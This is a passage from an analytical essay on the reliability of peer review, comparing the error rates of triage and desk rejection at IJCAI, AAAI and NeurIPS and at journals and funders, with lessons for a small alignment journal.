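Going from four reviewers to eight adds ten points and, at two hours per review, takes another eight expert hours per paper. The ten-point gain may be an overestimate, because the area chair's decision is noisy too. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) included this noise in a simulation of ICLR 2020. Going from two reviewers to five raised the share by only 3%, and no number of reviewers could raise it above 75%. Adding reviewers helped more in Huang's simulations, where going from two to four lowered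 the share of split decisions by 5 to 8 points.

Venues that are short of experts shouldn't add reviewers just to make decisions more consistent, because that takes too many of them. Finding errors is a better reason to add a reviewer. Reviewers' criticisms overlap so little that a fourth reviewer will usually notice something the other three missed, which may well be worth the time for a paper that depends on a long proof.

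### How well could perfect triage score?

Noise in full review also limits how good any triage can look. In the model, if an editor saw shared quality perfectly and rejected as many papers as a NeurIPS committee does, a real committee would still accept about 11% of those rejects. That figure would be 15% if a second committee made the rejections and 23% if a lottery did, so a perfect editor would beat chance by only 12 points. A small audit could easily fail to distinguish an excellent editor from a mediocre one.

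*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes the same point about funding: low agreement among reviewers limits how closely any outside score, whether from citation counts or an AI system, can match their verdicts. A weak match may therefore be due to disagreement among the reviewers rather than a flaw in the score.

### Journals and funders

NeurIPS reviewing is roughly as consistent as journal reviewing. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34, which means that about a third of the variation in scores reflected agreement between reviewers. Huang estimated 0.26 to 0.32 for NeurIPS. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, journal reviewers averaged 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.35 for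 the 2021 NeurIPS committees, which had the advantage of combining several opinions.

The true figure for journals may be lower than 0.34. Larger studies found less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies tend to get published only when they find high agreement. An average that gives larger studies more weight is 0.23.

They also found no significant difference in agreement between the natural and social sciences, so mathematical alignment papers may not be much easier to agree on than conceptual ones. Agreement also did not differ significantly between reviewers who judged whole papers and those who judged only abstracts. This is mildly good news for triage, since judging an abstract need not be noisier than judging a full paper. But reviewers who read only abstracts could be agreeing about the writing.

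Nobody seems to have repeated this analysis for journals recently, and the nearest new evidence concerns grants. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, examining factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Several factors were associated with disagreement, but most of the effects were small. An editor probably can't remove much of the disagreement just by choosing reviewers based on these characteristics.

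Using more reviewers didn't make decisions consistent in an older study of grants, either. Boudreau recounts that in 1981 researchers got about a dozen new reviews for each of 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already decided on. The new average scores correlated with the old ones at 0.60 to 0.66, and the funding decision would have been reversed for 25–30% of the proposals. This was a hard test of consistency, because half of the proposals had won funding and the rest had only narrowly missed it.

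### Agreement is not correctness

All of these studies measure agreement. A shared bias, such as a taste for polish, can raise agreement without improving the decisions, and the "shared quality" in the model includes any such bias.

Among the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later (0.05), though there was a weak correlation among the rejected papers. Some weakening is expected among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly with citations (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence think this is because clearly written papers both make reviewers confident and attract citations.

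They also argue that if a committee must make mistakes, inconsistent ones are better. An unlucky author can submit the paper elsewhere, but if every reviewer has the same blind spot, the paper will be rejected everywhere. This is a particular danger in alignment, where a few venues draw on the same small circle of experts.

Some disagreement is a sign of good reviewing. An editor who sends a paper on deceptive AI to a decision theorist and an experimentalist should expect different complaints from each. Two experimentalists would agree more often, but they might both miss a flaw in the theory.

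No alignment venue has published a duplicate-review experiment, so nobody knows whether alignment reviewers are more or less consistent than these. ILIAD assigned reviewers at random, which probably made its decisions noisier than NeurIPS's. The Alignment Journal picks each reviewer by hand and has no quota of acceptances to fill, which may make its decisions more consistent. A single small venue would struggle to measure its own consistency. If a journal reviewed 50 papers twice and the first set of reviewers accepted 15, the share of those 15 that the second set also accepted would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

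## How often does triage reject papers that full review would accept?

Three large AI conferences estimated that full review would have accepted about 3%, 6% and 8% of the papers they rejected at triage. The share of acceptable papers that triage rejected varied much more, from about 3% to about 24%, partly because one conference rejected about a tenth of its submissions at triage and another rejected nearly half.

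At all three conferences, at least two people looked at each paper before it was rejected, while at a small alignment journal one editor may decide alone. That editor may know the field better, but has no one else to catch a mistake.

### IJCAI 2020: an audit of 100 rejects

The most informative check comes from IJCAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. Its main track received 5,147 submissions in 2020, and 4,804 remained after the organisers removed those that broke the rules. Bessiere (2021), in *Lessons learned from Summary Reject phase*, describes how the conference cut that number before full review:

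1. Seven or ten senior committee members, depending on the subject area, each spent 5 to 10 minutes on a paper and voted on whether it deserved full review. They could add a sentence explaining the vote. On average, each of them handled 38 papers.
2. An area chair made the decision, either from the votes alone or after looking at the paper. Each chair had about 52 papers.
3. The papers that passed went to full review.

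After excluding papers that authors withdrew or that broke the rules, Bessiere analyzed 4,734. The chairs rejected 2,268 of them, or 48%. Bessiere then picked 100 of the rejected papers at random and sent them to full review under a different senior member and a different area chair. Eight of the 100 were accepted.

The error rate among rejects was therefore 8%. With a sample of only 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The share of good papers lost follows from the same numbers:

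- 8% of 2,268 rejects is about 181 papers that full review would have accepted.
- Full review accepted 583 of the 2,466 papers that passed triage.
- 181 ÷ (181 + 583) ≈ 24%.

If the true error rate was 4%, the skim lost about 14% of the good papers, and if it was 15%, the skim lost about 37%. On the central estimate, an acceptable paper had nearly a one in four chance of being rejected at the skim. Rejecting the same number of papers at random would have given an error rate of 16% and lost 48% of the good papers, about twice the share lost to the skim.

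Accepting all 181 papers would have made IJCAI's programme about 30% larger, so the committee would probably have raised its standard instead. Some of the 181 would then have displaced weaker papers, and others would have been rejected. Full review would also have been worse with nearly twice as many papers to read, so the 24% figure comes from comparing IJCAI's triage with a full review that the conference could not have staffed.

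The skim also took a lot of time. Seven to ten people spending 5 to 10 minutes each adds up to 35 to 100 minutes per paper, or 2,800 to 8,000 hours for the whole conference, before counting the chairs' time. If each review takes two hours, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume, and each paper gets three reviewers, triage saved about 13,000 hours of full review, for a net saving of roughly 5,000 to 10,000 hours. But the skimming took up the time of IJCAI's senior members. An alignment journal with eight senior editors couldn't ask all of them to skim every paper without taking time it most needs them to spend on other work.

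### Did the voters or the chairs make the mistakes?

The audit also shows where the voters and chairs disagreed. Bessiere counts the voters as favouring full review if at least half voted for it.

| | Chair sent the paper to full review | Chair rejected the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Voters favoured full review | 2,442 papers, of which 582 accepted (23.8%) | 1,109 papers; of 42 audited, 4 accepted (9.5%) |
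| Voters favoured rejection | 24 papers, of which 1 accepted (4.2%) | 1,159 papers; of 58 audited, 4 accepted (6.9%) |

Almost half of the chairs' rejections overruled the voters. Scaling up the audit results gives an estimate of about 106 papers among those rejections that full review would have accepted, and about 80 among the rejections everybody agreed on. The chairs overruled the voters to advance only 24 papers, and full review accepted one of them.

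Bessiere may be right that the real mistakes came more often from the chairs, but 4 of 42 and 4 of 58 are too close to tell apart. The chairs also seem to have added some information beyond the votes. Among papers that the voters favoured, full review accepted 23.8% of those the chairs passed and 9.5% of those they rejected. Some of that gap may still reflect the votes, if the chairs tended to reject papers that had won narrowly.

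Could IJCAI have done without the chairs? Bessiere worked out what would have happened if every paper with at least 66% of the votes had gone to full review and the rest had not. This rule would have passed 2,592 papers, slightly more than the chairs did. Two groups of papers would have changed places:

- The rule would have rejected 153 papers that the chairs passed. Full review had accepted 18 of these, or 11.8%.
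- The rule would have passed 12 of the 100 audited papers. Full review had accepted two of these, or 16.7%, and they were the two with the best reviews of all eight.

Votes alone therefore did better, and would also have spared the chairs the work, but this result depends on two papers. If full review had rejected one of them, the 16.7% would have fallen to 8.3% and the chairs would have appeared to do better. A venue could reasonably use votes alone to save its chairs' time, since there is no good evidence that this makes triage worse. It should not expect better decisions, though.

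The votes predicted the outcome of full review, at least for groups of papers. Bessiere grouped the papers by their share of yes-votes and compared that share with each group's acceptance rate. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.96 when weighted by group size. Individual papers were much less predictable. Of the 112 papers with exactly 70% yes-votes, full review accepted 25, or 22%.

It is less clear how many voters a venue needs. Among papers with at most five votes, the correlation was 0.65, well below the 0.85 for all papers. But when larger groups counted for more, the correlation was 0.93 with at most five votes and at least 0.95 with more. Five voters might therefore do nearly as well as ten.

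### Were the eight really mistakes?

Bessiere read the reviews and discussions of all eight accepted papers and thought only two were clear errors. The voters had liked both. An area chair had rejected one for lacking an evaluation, though none of its four reviewers mentioned this, and had rejected the other without giving a reason.

The other six were more doubtful. Two were borderline papers that a generous senior member had let through. One was strong but very narrow, and the voters had questioned whether it belonged at IJCAI. Another had misleading keywords, chosen to avoid specialist reviewers, and triage had rejected it for that reason, on Bessiere's own recommendation. Full reviewers accepted the last two despite agreeing that one had a weak evaluation and the other was badly written and of limited interest.

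With only two errors in 100, the error rate would be 2%, and the share of good papers lost about 7%. But these figures are too generous to the triage, because Bessiere re-examined only the eight acceptances, which can only lower the error rate. Full review makes mistakes in both directions, so some of the 92 rejected papers were presumably good ones with unlucky reviews. The calculation also still counts all 583 papers accepted in the normal way, some of which must have been doubtful too.

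The voters' comments suggest that people who skim a paper notice an apparent lack of novelty more readily than technical problems. They wrote "lack of novelty" or "too incremental" much more often than full reviewers did and complained less often about technical weaknesses or flaws, as one would expect from people with ten minutes per paper. This is a bad combination for alignment theory, because triage could reject a correct proof of something that sounds familiar and would probably pass an exciting theorem with a broken proof.

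At triage, the chairs also rejected 48.9% of papers in the popular fields of machine learning, computer vision and language processing, compared with 28.3% in IJCAI's other areas (leaving out two mixed ones). Full review accepted 3 of the 43 audited papers from the popular fields and 4 of the 44 from the others. Since the error rates were similar, Bessiere concludes that triage was not too selective in the popular fields.

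However, if the figures are taken at face value, triage lost a larger share of the good papers in the popular fields (about 24%) than in the others (about 11%). The error rates among rejects were similar, but the popular fields had far more rejects for every accepted paper. Full review also accepted a smaller share of the papers that passed triage in those fields (21.4% against 27.6%). Bessiere may therefore still be right that submissions there were weaker on average, but a good machine-learning paper would still have been at greater risk of rejection at triage.

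These figures by field do not quite fit together. If 44% of the rejects, or about 1,000 papers, came from the less popular areas, then at a rejection rate of 28.3% those areas would have sent about 2,500 papers to full review, which is more than the whole conference did. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so either Bessiere's sample favoured the smaller areas or one of the figures is wrong. The overall 8% is probably still about right, because the audited papers from both groups of areas had error rates close to it.

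### AAAI 2021: two reviews first

AAAI, another general AI conference, used two-phase review in 2021. In *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences*, Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues (2022) explain why they designed this process instead of copying IJCAI's skim. They expected skimming to be noisy and to reflect unconscious biases about a paper's superficial features. Skimming would also have been a huge job for the chairs, and authors dislike being rejected without reviews.

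In Phase 1, each paper got two full reviews. If both reviewers recommended rejection and were confident enough, AAAI rejected the paper and sent the reviews to its authors, who had no chance to reply. AAAI rejected 2,615 of the 7,133 papers (37%) this way. In Phase 2, each remaining paper got at least two more reviewers, a reply from its authors and a discussion.

Leyton-Brown and colleagues estimate that only 2.9% of these would eventually have been accepted. They acknowledge that the cleanest test would have been to promote some randomly chosen rejects to Phase 2, as Bessiere had done at IJCAI. Instead they used 231 papers that AAAI had promoted regardless of their scores, because a review was missing or the reviewers were not confident. AAAI eventually accepted 16 of them.

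Each of the 231 papers had at least four confident reviews, so Phase 1 could be replayed by picking two of a paper's reviews at random and checking whether that pair would have led to rejection. A paper with four reviews has six possible pairs, and in some of them both reviews may recommend rejection even if the paper was eventually accepted. Among the replayed rejections, 2.9% involved a paper that AAAI had accepted.

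This is an ingenious use of the data, but the estimate is probably lower than an independent full review would have produced.

**AAAI accepted 6.9% of the 231 papers, compared with 21% of papers overall.** Presumably, reviewers are more often missing or unsure when a paper is obscure or hard to follow. Even bad triage will reject few acceptable papers from a group that contains few of them.

A rough correction compares the odds of acceptance, which were 16 to 215 (0.074) in the promoted group and 2.9 to 97.1 (0.030) among the replayed rejections. Two confident rejections therefore cut the odds by about 60%. Applying the same reduction to the whole conference's odds of 21 to 79 (0.27) gives 0.11, which is an error rate of about 10%.

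That correction may well be too large, because the 16 accepted papers were probably weaker than AAAI's usual acceptances, and an outstanding paper is less likely to get two confident rejections than a marginal one. It also depends on only 16 papers. But it shows that the real rate could be several times the published one without contradicting the data.

**The early reviewers also helped make the later decision.** A promoted paper kept its first reviews, so a paper with two confident rejections needed strong support from the other reviewers. This is fair for estimating what AAAI itself would have done with the paper in Phase 2. At IJCAI, though, the audited papers got new reviewers, and a new committee would be more forgiving because it wouldn't see the two negative reviews.

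In the previous section's bell-curve model of NeurIPS reviewing, if a full committee rejected the 37% of papers it liked least, a new committee would accept between 5% and 6% of those papers. Two reviewers are unlikely to do better than a full committee, so 2.9% is implausibly low as an estimate of the share of their rejections that a new committee would accept.

**Reviewers may have changed their scores during discussion.** AAAI's reviewers could revise their reviews after seeing the authors' replies and each other's reviews. If the replay used the revised scores, accepted papers would have fewer pairs of negative reviews than they had initially, which would lower the estimate further.

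At an error rate of 2.9%, AAAI's Phase 1 rejected about 76 acceptable papers. The conference accepted about 1,500 (21% of 7,133), so it lost about 5% of all acceptable papers. At an error rate of 10%, it would have lost about 260, or 15%. Both losses are lower than IJCAI's 24%, which is unsurprising because two careful readings should be more accurate than a skim.

### What two-phase review saves

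Two careful readings also use more expert time. At two hours per review, AAAI spent four hours on each paper it rejected in Phase 1. In earlier years each paper got three reviews, so AAAI saved one review on each of the 2,615 rejected papers. It used these saved reviews, about 12% of all reviews, on the remaining papers.

AAAI intended this because it wanted better decisions on borderline papers. Near the acceptance threshold, a paper's average score could move by up to two points on a ten-point scale depending on which three of its reviewers were counted. The saving is small for a venue that wants to reduce its total reviewing load. If an alignment journal planned three reviews for each of 100 submissions and had AAAI's rejection rate, it would save 37 of 300 reviews.

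At AAAI, area chairs accepted a larger share of papers than usual in Phase 2, after the weakest had been removed. They recommended accepting 37.6% of Phase 2 papers, or 22.2% of all submissions, close to the conference's five-year average of 22.9%. Some researchers had worried that chairs would still accept only about a fifth of the papers they saw, as they were used to doing, and so reject many good papers that had passed Phase 1. An audit of Phase 1 would not catch this problem.

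The ban on replies is harder to defend. Reviewers sometimes make criticisms that the paper already refutes, and authors rejected in Phase 1 could not point this out. PLDI, a programming languages conference, requires at least three reviews and lets the authors respond before it rejects a paper early. That takes up most of the reviewer time that early rejection would save, but a small venue could allow a short reply after two reviews with almost no extra work for its reviewers.

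### ICML 2022 and later evidence

AAAI kept two-phase review in 2022, and IJCAI and ICML adopted it the same year. ICML had apparently been the first conference to split reviewing into two phases, in 2009, but it stopped in 2011 because so much of the process was manual.

ICML's 2022 version had more safeguards than AAAI's. Each paper got two reviewers in the first phase, at least one of them experienced. If both marked the paper for rejection, a meta-reviewer, whose role resembles an area chair's, read the reviews. ICML's *How to be a good meta-reviewer?* told meta-reviewers to recommend rejection conservatively and only with sufficient grounds. Senior meta-reviewers then checked the recommendations, and the program chairs made the final decisions. These safeguards should reduce false rejections, but ICML does not seem to have published an error rate.

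*AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) reports that the conference had 22,423 papers under review after removing those that were empty, too long, wrongly formatted or not anonymous. The conference then desk-rejected 141 because they had also been submitted elsewhere. These newer figures cover rule enforcement and don't show whether the conference rejected any good papers by mistake.

Two-phase review may do worse today than in 2021. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) estimates the correlation between two reviewers' underlying opinions of the same ICLR paper before any discussion. It fell every year, from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027, while the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458. The last two years' ratings are snapshots taken under unusual conditions, so the exact figures may be off. Huang found no robust trend at ICLR up to 2025, but used public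 scores, which reviewers can revise after discussion. Early rejections have to rely on the scores reviewers give before discussion.

In the bell-curve model, this decline raises the share of rejected papers that full review would accept. Suppose a venue rejects the 37% of papers with the lowest average scores from two reviewers, and full review by four new reviewers would accept 22% of all submissions. The new reviewers would accept about 8% of the rejected papers with the 2023 correlation and about 11% with the 2027 correlation. If the venue rejected papers at random, they would accept 22% of them.

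*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* notes that acceptance can become less informative either because reviewers disagree more or because papers have become more alike. The second cause would be worse for triage based on a quick read. If AI tools now give weak papers the same fluent prose and tidy structure as strong ones, a reader with ten minutes has lost some of the best clues to quality, and IJCAI's 8% figure from 2020 may be optimistic too.

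### NeurIPS 2020: a light read

NeurIPS tried summary rejection in 2020, with a simpler design than IJCAI's, and dropped it a year later. Under its *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020), each area chair had about 20 submissions and two weeks to flag the ones to reject. A senior area chair, who supervised about seven area chairs, then had one week to check their choices. Neither could see the authors' names at this stage.

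Yuan (2020) reports in *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* that the conference received 9,467 full submissions. Of these, 184 were withdrawn by their authors or removed by the organisers for breaking rules. Reviewers got 8,186 papers, so the chairs must have summarily rejected about 1,097, or just under 12%. The conference accepted 1,903.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021*, the next program chairs' post on changes to the process, say that an experiment in 2020 had shown that full review would have accepted roughly 6% of the desk-rejected papers. They do not say how many papers the experiment covered, so its margin of error is unknown. If 6% is right, the arithmetic is:

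- 6% of 1,097 rejects is about 66 good papers.
- 66 ÷ (66 + 1,903) ≈ 3%.

NeurIPS lost a much smaller share of its good papers than IJCAI did because it rejected so few papers at this stage. The error rate among its rejected papers was nearly as high as IJCAI's.

An error rate of 6% is poor for such light triage. In the bell-curve model, a full committee that rejected the same number of papers would have an error rate of about 2%. The NeurIPS chairs apparently flagged a fair number of papers that were not among the worst. An area chair acting alone had no other voters to correct a hasty impression, and the senior area chair checked only the papers already flagged.

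The savings were also modest. An area chair read about 20 papers to reject two or three, which saved reviewers about 14 hours. If the light read took 15 minutes per paper, the chair spent five hours to save those 14. Beygelzimer and colleagues gave the 6% and the chairs' time as the reasons for stopping, while Leyton-Brown and colleagues cited negative feedback. Both explanations are probably partly right.

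Synced's *Poorly-Explained NeurIPS 2020 Desk-Rejects Peeve ML Researchers* (2020) collected complaints from authors whose papers were rejected with little explanation. Chairs chose from a list of one-sentence reasons and could write more only if they first selected "other reasons". Sinead Williamson, a statistician who was both a rejected author and an area chair, objected most to the lack of feedback because it gave no help in improving the paper. Suvrit Sra of MIT described students who had no idea what had gone wrong. Another chair, Aurelien Lucchi, proposed making a written explanation compulsory.

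Requiring chairs to explain each rejection might also have reduced the errors. A chair who has to write two specific sentences about a paper must at least find a specific fault in it, which the senior chair can then check. This adds little work when a chair rejects only two or three papers.

### The measurements side by side

The table compares the three estimates with a benchmark for full review, based on the duplicate reviews that Beygelzimer and colleagues analysed. The last column gives the modelled error rate of a full NeurIPS committee that rejected the same share of papers, judged against a new committee's decisions.

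| | Expert time per paper | Share rejected | Error rate among rejects | Share of good papers lost | Error rate for a full committee (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJCAI 2020, votes and a chair | 35–100 minutes, plus the chair | 48% | 8% (4–15%) | 24% (14–37%) | 4% |
| AAAI 2021, two reviews | About 4 hours | 37% | 2.9%, perhaps up to 10% | 5%, perhaps up to 15% | 5–6% |
| NeurIPS 2020, light read and cross-check | Not published | 12% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
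| NeurIPS 2021, one full committee judged by another | 6 hours or more | 77% | 15% | 51% | – |

All three kinds of triage had a lower error rate than the 15% for full review, but their decisions were not better. The NeurIPS committee also had to reject papers near the threshold, which are harder to judge. The last column removes most of this advantage by comparing triage with a full committee that rejects the same share of papers. In that comparison, IJCAI's error rate is about twice the committee's, and NeurIPS's is about three times the committee's.

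Even this comparison is rough, because the model assumes that every conference's reviewers are as noisy as those at NeurIPS in 2021, and IJCAI's may have been more or less noisy. IJCAI's margin of error extends down to 4%, so its triage could conceivably have matched a full committee. AAAI's figure is the hardest to interpret, because its early reviewers also influenced the decisions used to judge them.

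The share of papers desk-rejected matters as much as the error rate. A journal might receive 100 papers a year, 20 of them good. If it desk-rejects 12 with NeurIPS's error rate, it will lose a good paper roughly every 17 months. If it desk-rejects 48 with IJCAI's error rate, it will lose about four a year.

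## What became of papers that journals rejected without review?

Most papers rejected without review eventually appeared somewhere else, and as a group they got fewer citations than papers that editors had sent to reviewers. Judged by citations, an editor's quick look is informative on average, but it seems much less reliable for the few papers that later became famous.

### Three medical journals and their most-cited rejects

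In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015), Siler, Lee and Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted about ten years earlier to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The three journals published 62 of them, other journals published 757, and the remaining 189 disappeared or changed beyond recognition.

Papers with more enthusiastic reviews generally got more citations, and Siler thought the gatekeepers had done a good job on the whole. But the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without review. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE, 2016) drew the lesson in *B – Peer review effectiveness* that methods which raise the average quality of published work may also raise the risk of rejecting outstanding work.

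The result is less damning than it sounds, because these journals rejected nearly everything. Of the 1,008 manuscripts, 772 (77%) were desk-rejected by at least one of them. If desk rejection were unrelated to later citations, we would expect about 11 of the top 14 papers to have been desk-rejected, with about a one-in-three chance of 12 or more. Choosing 62 of the 819 published papers at random would also have missed all of the top 14 about a third of the time.

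So the study doesn't show that editors are biased against brilliant papers. It also gives no sign that editors can recognise such papers, even though publication in *The Lancet* should itself have helped the accepted papers reach the top 14.

In a reasonable reply for The BMJ in December 2014, Theodora Bloom pointed out that its editors do not select papers for the citations they might attract. Fiona Godlee, then its editor-in-chief, gave the example of an excellent biotechnology study that a clinical journal would be right to decline.

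### What economics editors learn from a quick look

Card and DellaVigna (2017, *What do Editors Maximize?*) studied a much larger sample of 29,868 submissions to four leading economics journals, which desk-rejected roughly half of them. They compared papers that were about equally likely to avoid desk rejection, based on their authors' publication records, team sizes and fields. Any remaining difference in citations should then mostly reflect what the editors had noticed in the papers themselves.

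- Papers that editors sent to referees got about 2.1 times as many citations as desk-rejected papers.
- Papers that referees saw and the journal then rejected got about 1.8 times as many.

The second comparison is more useful because the journal published neither group. It is still imperfect because authors in the refereed group also received reports they could use to improve their papers.

Card and DellaVigna estimate that an editor's first impression of a paper correlates at about 0.32 with the part of its later citations that its authors' track records and other visible facts don't predict. Reviewers' ratings at a leading chemistry journal correlated with citations at between 0.17 and 0.34. The fields and methods differ, but a good editor's quick look may predict citations about as well as reviewers do.

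Whether a paper is rejected without review may also depend a good deal on which editor screens it. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, a critique of editors' unexplained decisions, reports only modest agreement among several editors of one journal who screened the same submissions.

### An accidental audit in chemistry

The records of the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie* allow something close to an audit of desk rejection. Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *The validity of staff editors' initial evaluations of manuscripts*, studied 1,899 manuscripts that the journal reviewed in 2000. The editors had rated most of these before sending them out for review, so Bornmann and Daniel could compare those ratings with citations over the three years after publication, wherever the papers appeared.

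| Editor's first rating | Papers with citation data | Median citations |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 25 | 22 |
| Positive | 222 | 15 |
| Undecided | 1,201 | 11 |
| Negative | 133 | 7 |
| Very negative | 7 | 3 |

The ratings put the groups in the right order, although the gap between the top two could be due to chance. But the editors were undecided about two-thirds of the papers.

If the editors had desk-rejected the 155 papers they rated negative or very negative, they would have rejected 21 that full review accepted. So 14% of the rejections would have been mistakes, compared with 46% if they had rejected papers at random. The journal would have lost only 2% of the papers it accepted, because it would have desk-rejected so few. Still, of the 20 lost papers with citation data, 15 received more than one and a half times the average number of citations for their field.

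The 14% could be too low, because the same editors made the final decisions and may have stuck to their first impressions. But the sample also leaves out any papers so poor that the editors never sent them to reviewers, which could make the figure too high.

*The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* (2010), by the same two researchers, examines the journal's decisions after full review. It classes 15% of all manuscripts as wrongly accepted, because they did no better than the average rejected paper, and another 15% as wrongly rejected, because they did at least as well as the average accepted one. The journal rejected 54% of manuscripts, so more than a quarter of its rejections were wrong by this measure.

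### Where rejected AI papers went

In AI, most follow-up studies track papers that conferences rejected after full review. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680. Of these, 427 had appeared at other venues, 177 were only on arXiv, and 76 were PDFs with no venue. AAAI was the most common venue, with 72 papers, and NeurIPS accepted 15 in a later year.

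Among the rejected papers, review scores correlated weakly with citations (0.22). Among the accepted papers, quality scores did not track citations. Reviewers had also said whether each paper might have a major impact, and for accepted papers those answers correlated weakly with citations (0.16). The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, used 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024 to test ways of rescuing good rejects, including letting one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the others. Wang ranked the papers by how far their highest score stood out from their other scores, and separately by their average score, then supposed that the conference had accepted the top of each list. With enough extra places to expand the programme by 10%, the papers with the best averages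 ended up 7.75 percentile points higher in citations. Papers chosen for a single standout score did about as well as papers chosen by lottery.

An editor with room for a few more papers should therefore probably start with the near misses. But Wang's measure averages percentiles, so a paper with ten thousand citations counts for barely more than one in the top 5%. Lone enthusiasts could be good at finding the rare paper that becomes very highly cited, and this measure might not show it.

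*ReviewGuard* (2026) lists recent papers that were widely cited after an initial rejection. MMBench, a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, collected 1,618 citations, and CogVLM, a model of that kind, collected 697. *ReviewGuard* notes that this doesn't prove the reviewers wrong. The Alignment Journal would also decline MMBench, because it is a benchmark paper.

Papers can also be judged by whether they changed the direction of later research. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, estimated this for ICLR papers from their citation networks and found practically no correlation with review scores. Accepted and rejected papers also had the same average on this measure. This is weak evidence against peer review because the measure seems unreliable, since it puts a celebrated best-paper winner on image generation at only the 26th percentile.

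### Why citations can mislead

**Publication brings citations.** Card and DellaVigna found that papers invited for revision got far more citations than similar rejected ones. The gap was much smaller among submissions too recent to have been printed, and they conclude that publication itself may explain about half of editors' apparent skill at choosing which papers to invite.

Conferences probably have a similar effect. Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process*, found a correlation of 0.46 between scores and citation rates across all ICLR 2020 submissions, but only 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among the rest. They attribute most of the overall correlation to the exposure that accepted papers get, which overstates its effect. Splitting papers into high and low scorers weakens a correlation even if exposure has no effect. In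 a bell-curve model with a quarter of papers accepted, the split alone would reduce 0.46 to about 0.25 among accepted papers and 0.35 among the rest. The observed correlations are lower still, so exposure probably does matter.

The same problem affects the evidence most favorable to desk rejection. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, asked authors about the history of 10,580 papers, mostly in ecology. Highly cited papers were 23% as likely as ordinary ones to have been desk-rejected, and 41% as likely to have been rejected after review. But a paper counted as highly cited if it had more citations than 90% of the papers in the journal that made the decision. Rejected papers usually had to reach that threshold from a less prominent journal, without the readership that helped accepted papers.

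Funders can test their decisions more cleanly by funding some of the proposals they rejected. Wang recounts that stimulus money once let the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants that had missed its cutoff. Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants above the cutoff. This suggests that the exact cutoff mattered little, but it is not evidence about proposals far below it.

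**Authors revise rejected papers and choose where to submit them next.** Revision may partly explain a rejected paper's later success, though authors sometimes have little time for it. In 2014, for example, AAAI's deadline came six days after NeurIPS announced its decisions. Authors also tend to try prestigious journals first. An earlier book on *Angewandte Chemie* took it as a sign of the journal's good judgment that none of the papers it rejected had appeared in a higher-impact journal. *The worthy on the unworthy*, a review in Times Higher Education, argued that this showed only that authors try less prestigious journals after a rejection.

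Famous authors attract citations, but comparing papers by the same author can avoid this bias. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) did this using authors' rankings of their own submissions. Among rejected papers, those that authors ranked high averaged 12.4 citations over the following 16 months, about twice as many as those they ranked low. Authors may promote their favourites harder, but they probably also know something that the reviewers missed.

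**Many papers disappear.** *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (2011) found that papers rejected after review were 1.5 times as likely to be published eventually as desk-rejected ones. A comparison limited to published papers therefore leaves out more of the desk rejects. The share of rejects that researchers could trace also varies widely:

| Venue | Rejected papers | Traced |
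|---|---|---|
| *Angewandte Chemie*, 2000 | 1,021 | 94% |
| Three medical journals | 946 | 80% |
| *Journal of General Internal Medicine* | 331 | 73% |
| ICLR, 2017–2024 (without 2020) | 10,625 | 70% |
| NeurIPS 2014 | 1,264 | 54% |

The journal figures count only papers that other journals published, while the NeurIPS figure includes preprints and stray PDFs, so the contrast is even greater than it looks. Some of the missing papers were surely bad, but an unknown number may have been good papers whose authors gave up, and citations can't be used to count them.

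Even the citation counts can be wrong. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) looked up 123 ICLR 2025 papers in two datasets. In the first, 57% had no citations after a year, but in the second, which was more complete, only 8% had none at the same date.

### When a few papers matter most

Most of these studies compare averages, which is a problem if a few papers account for much of a field's progress. Citations, at least, are concentrated. At ten computing conferences examined in *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025), the ten most-cited papers received 47% of all citations on average, while the bottom half received between 9% and 17%.

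Take a venue that receives 1,000 submissions, of which 200 are good. Suppose that two of the good papers are exceptional and worth 50 ordinary good ones each, so that the total value is 198 + 100 = 298. Two editors each desk-reject 400 papers:

- Editor A rejects 20 ordinary good papers. The error rate among rejects is 5%, and the venue loses 20 ÷ 298 = 7% of the value.
- Editor B rejects 5 ordinary good papers and one exceptional one. The error rate is 1.5%, but the venue loses 55 ÷ 298 = 18% of the value.

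Editor B appears more than three times as accurate but does more than twice the damage. An audit of 20 randomly chosen rejects would have only a 5% chance of including the exceptional paper.

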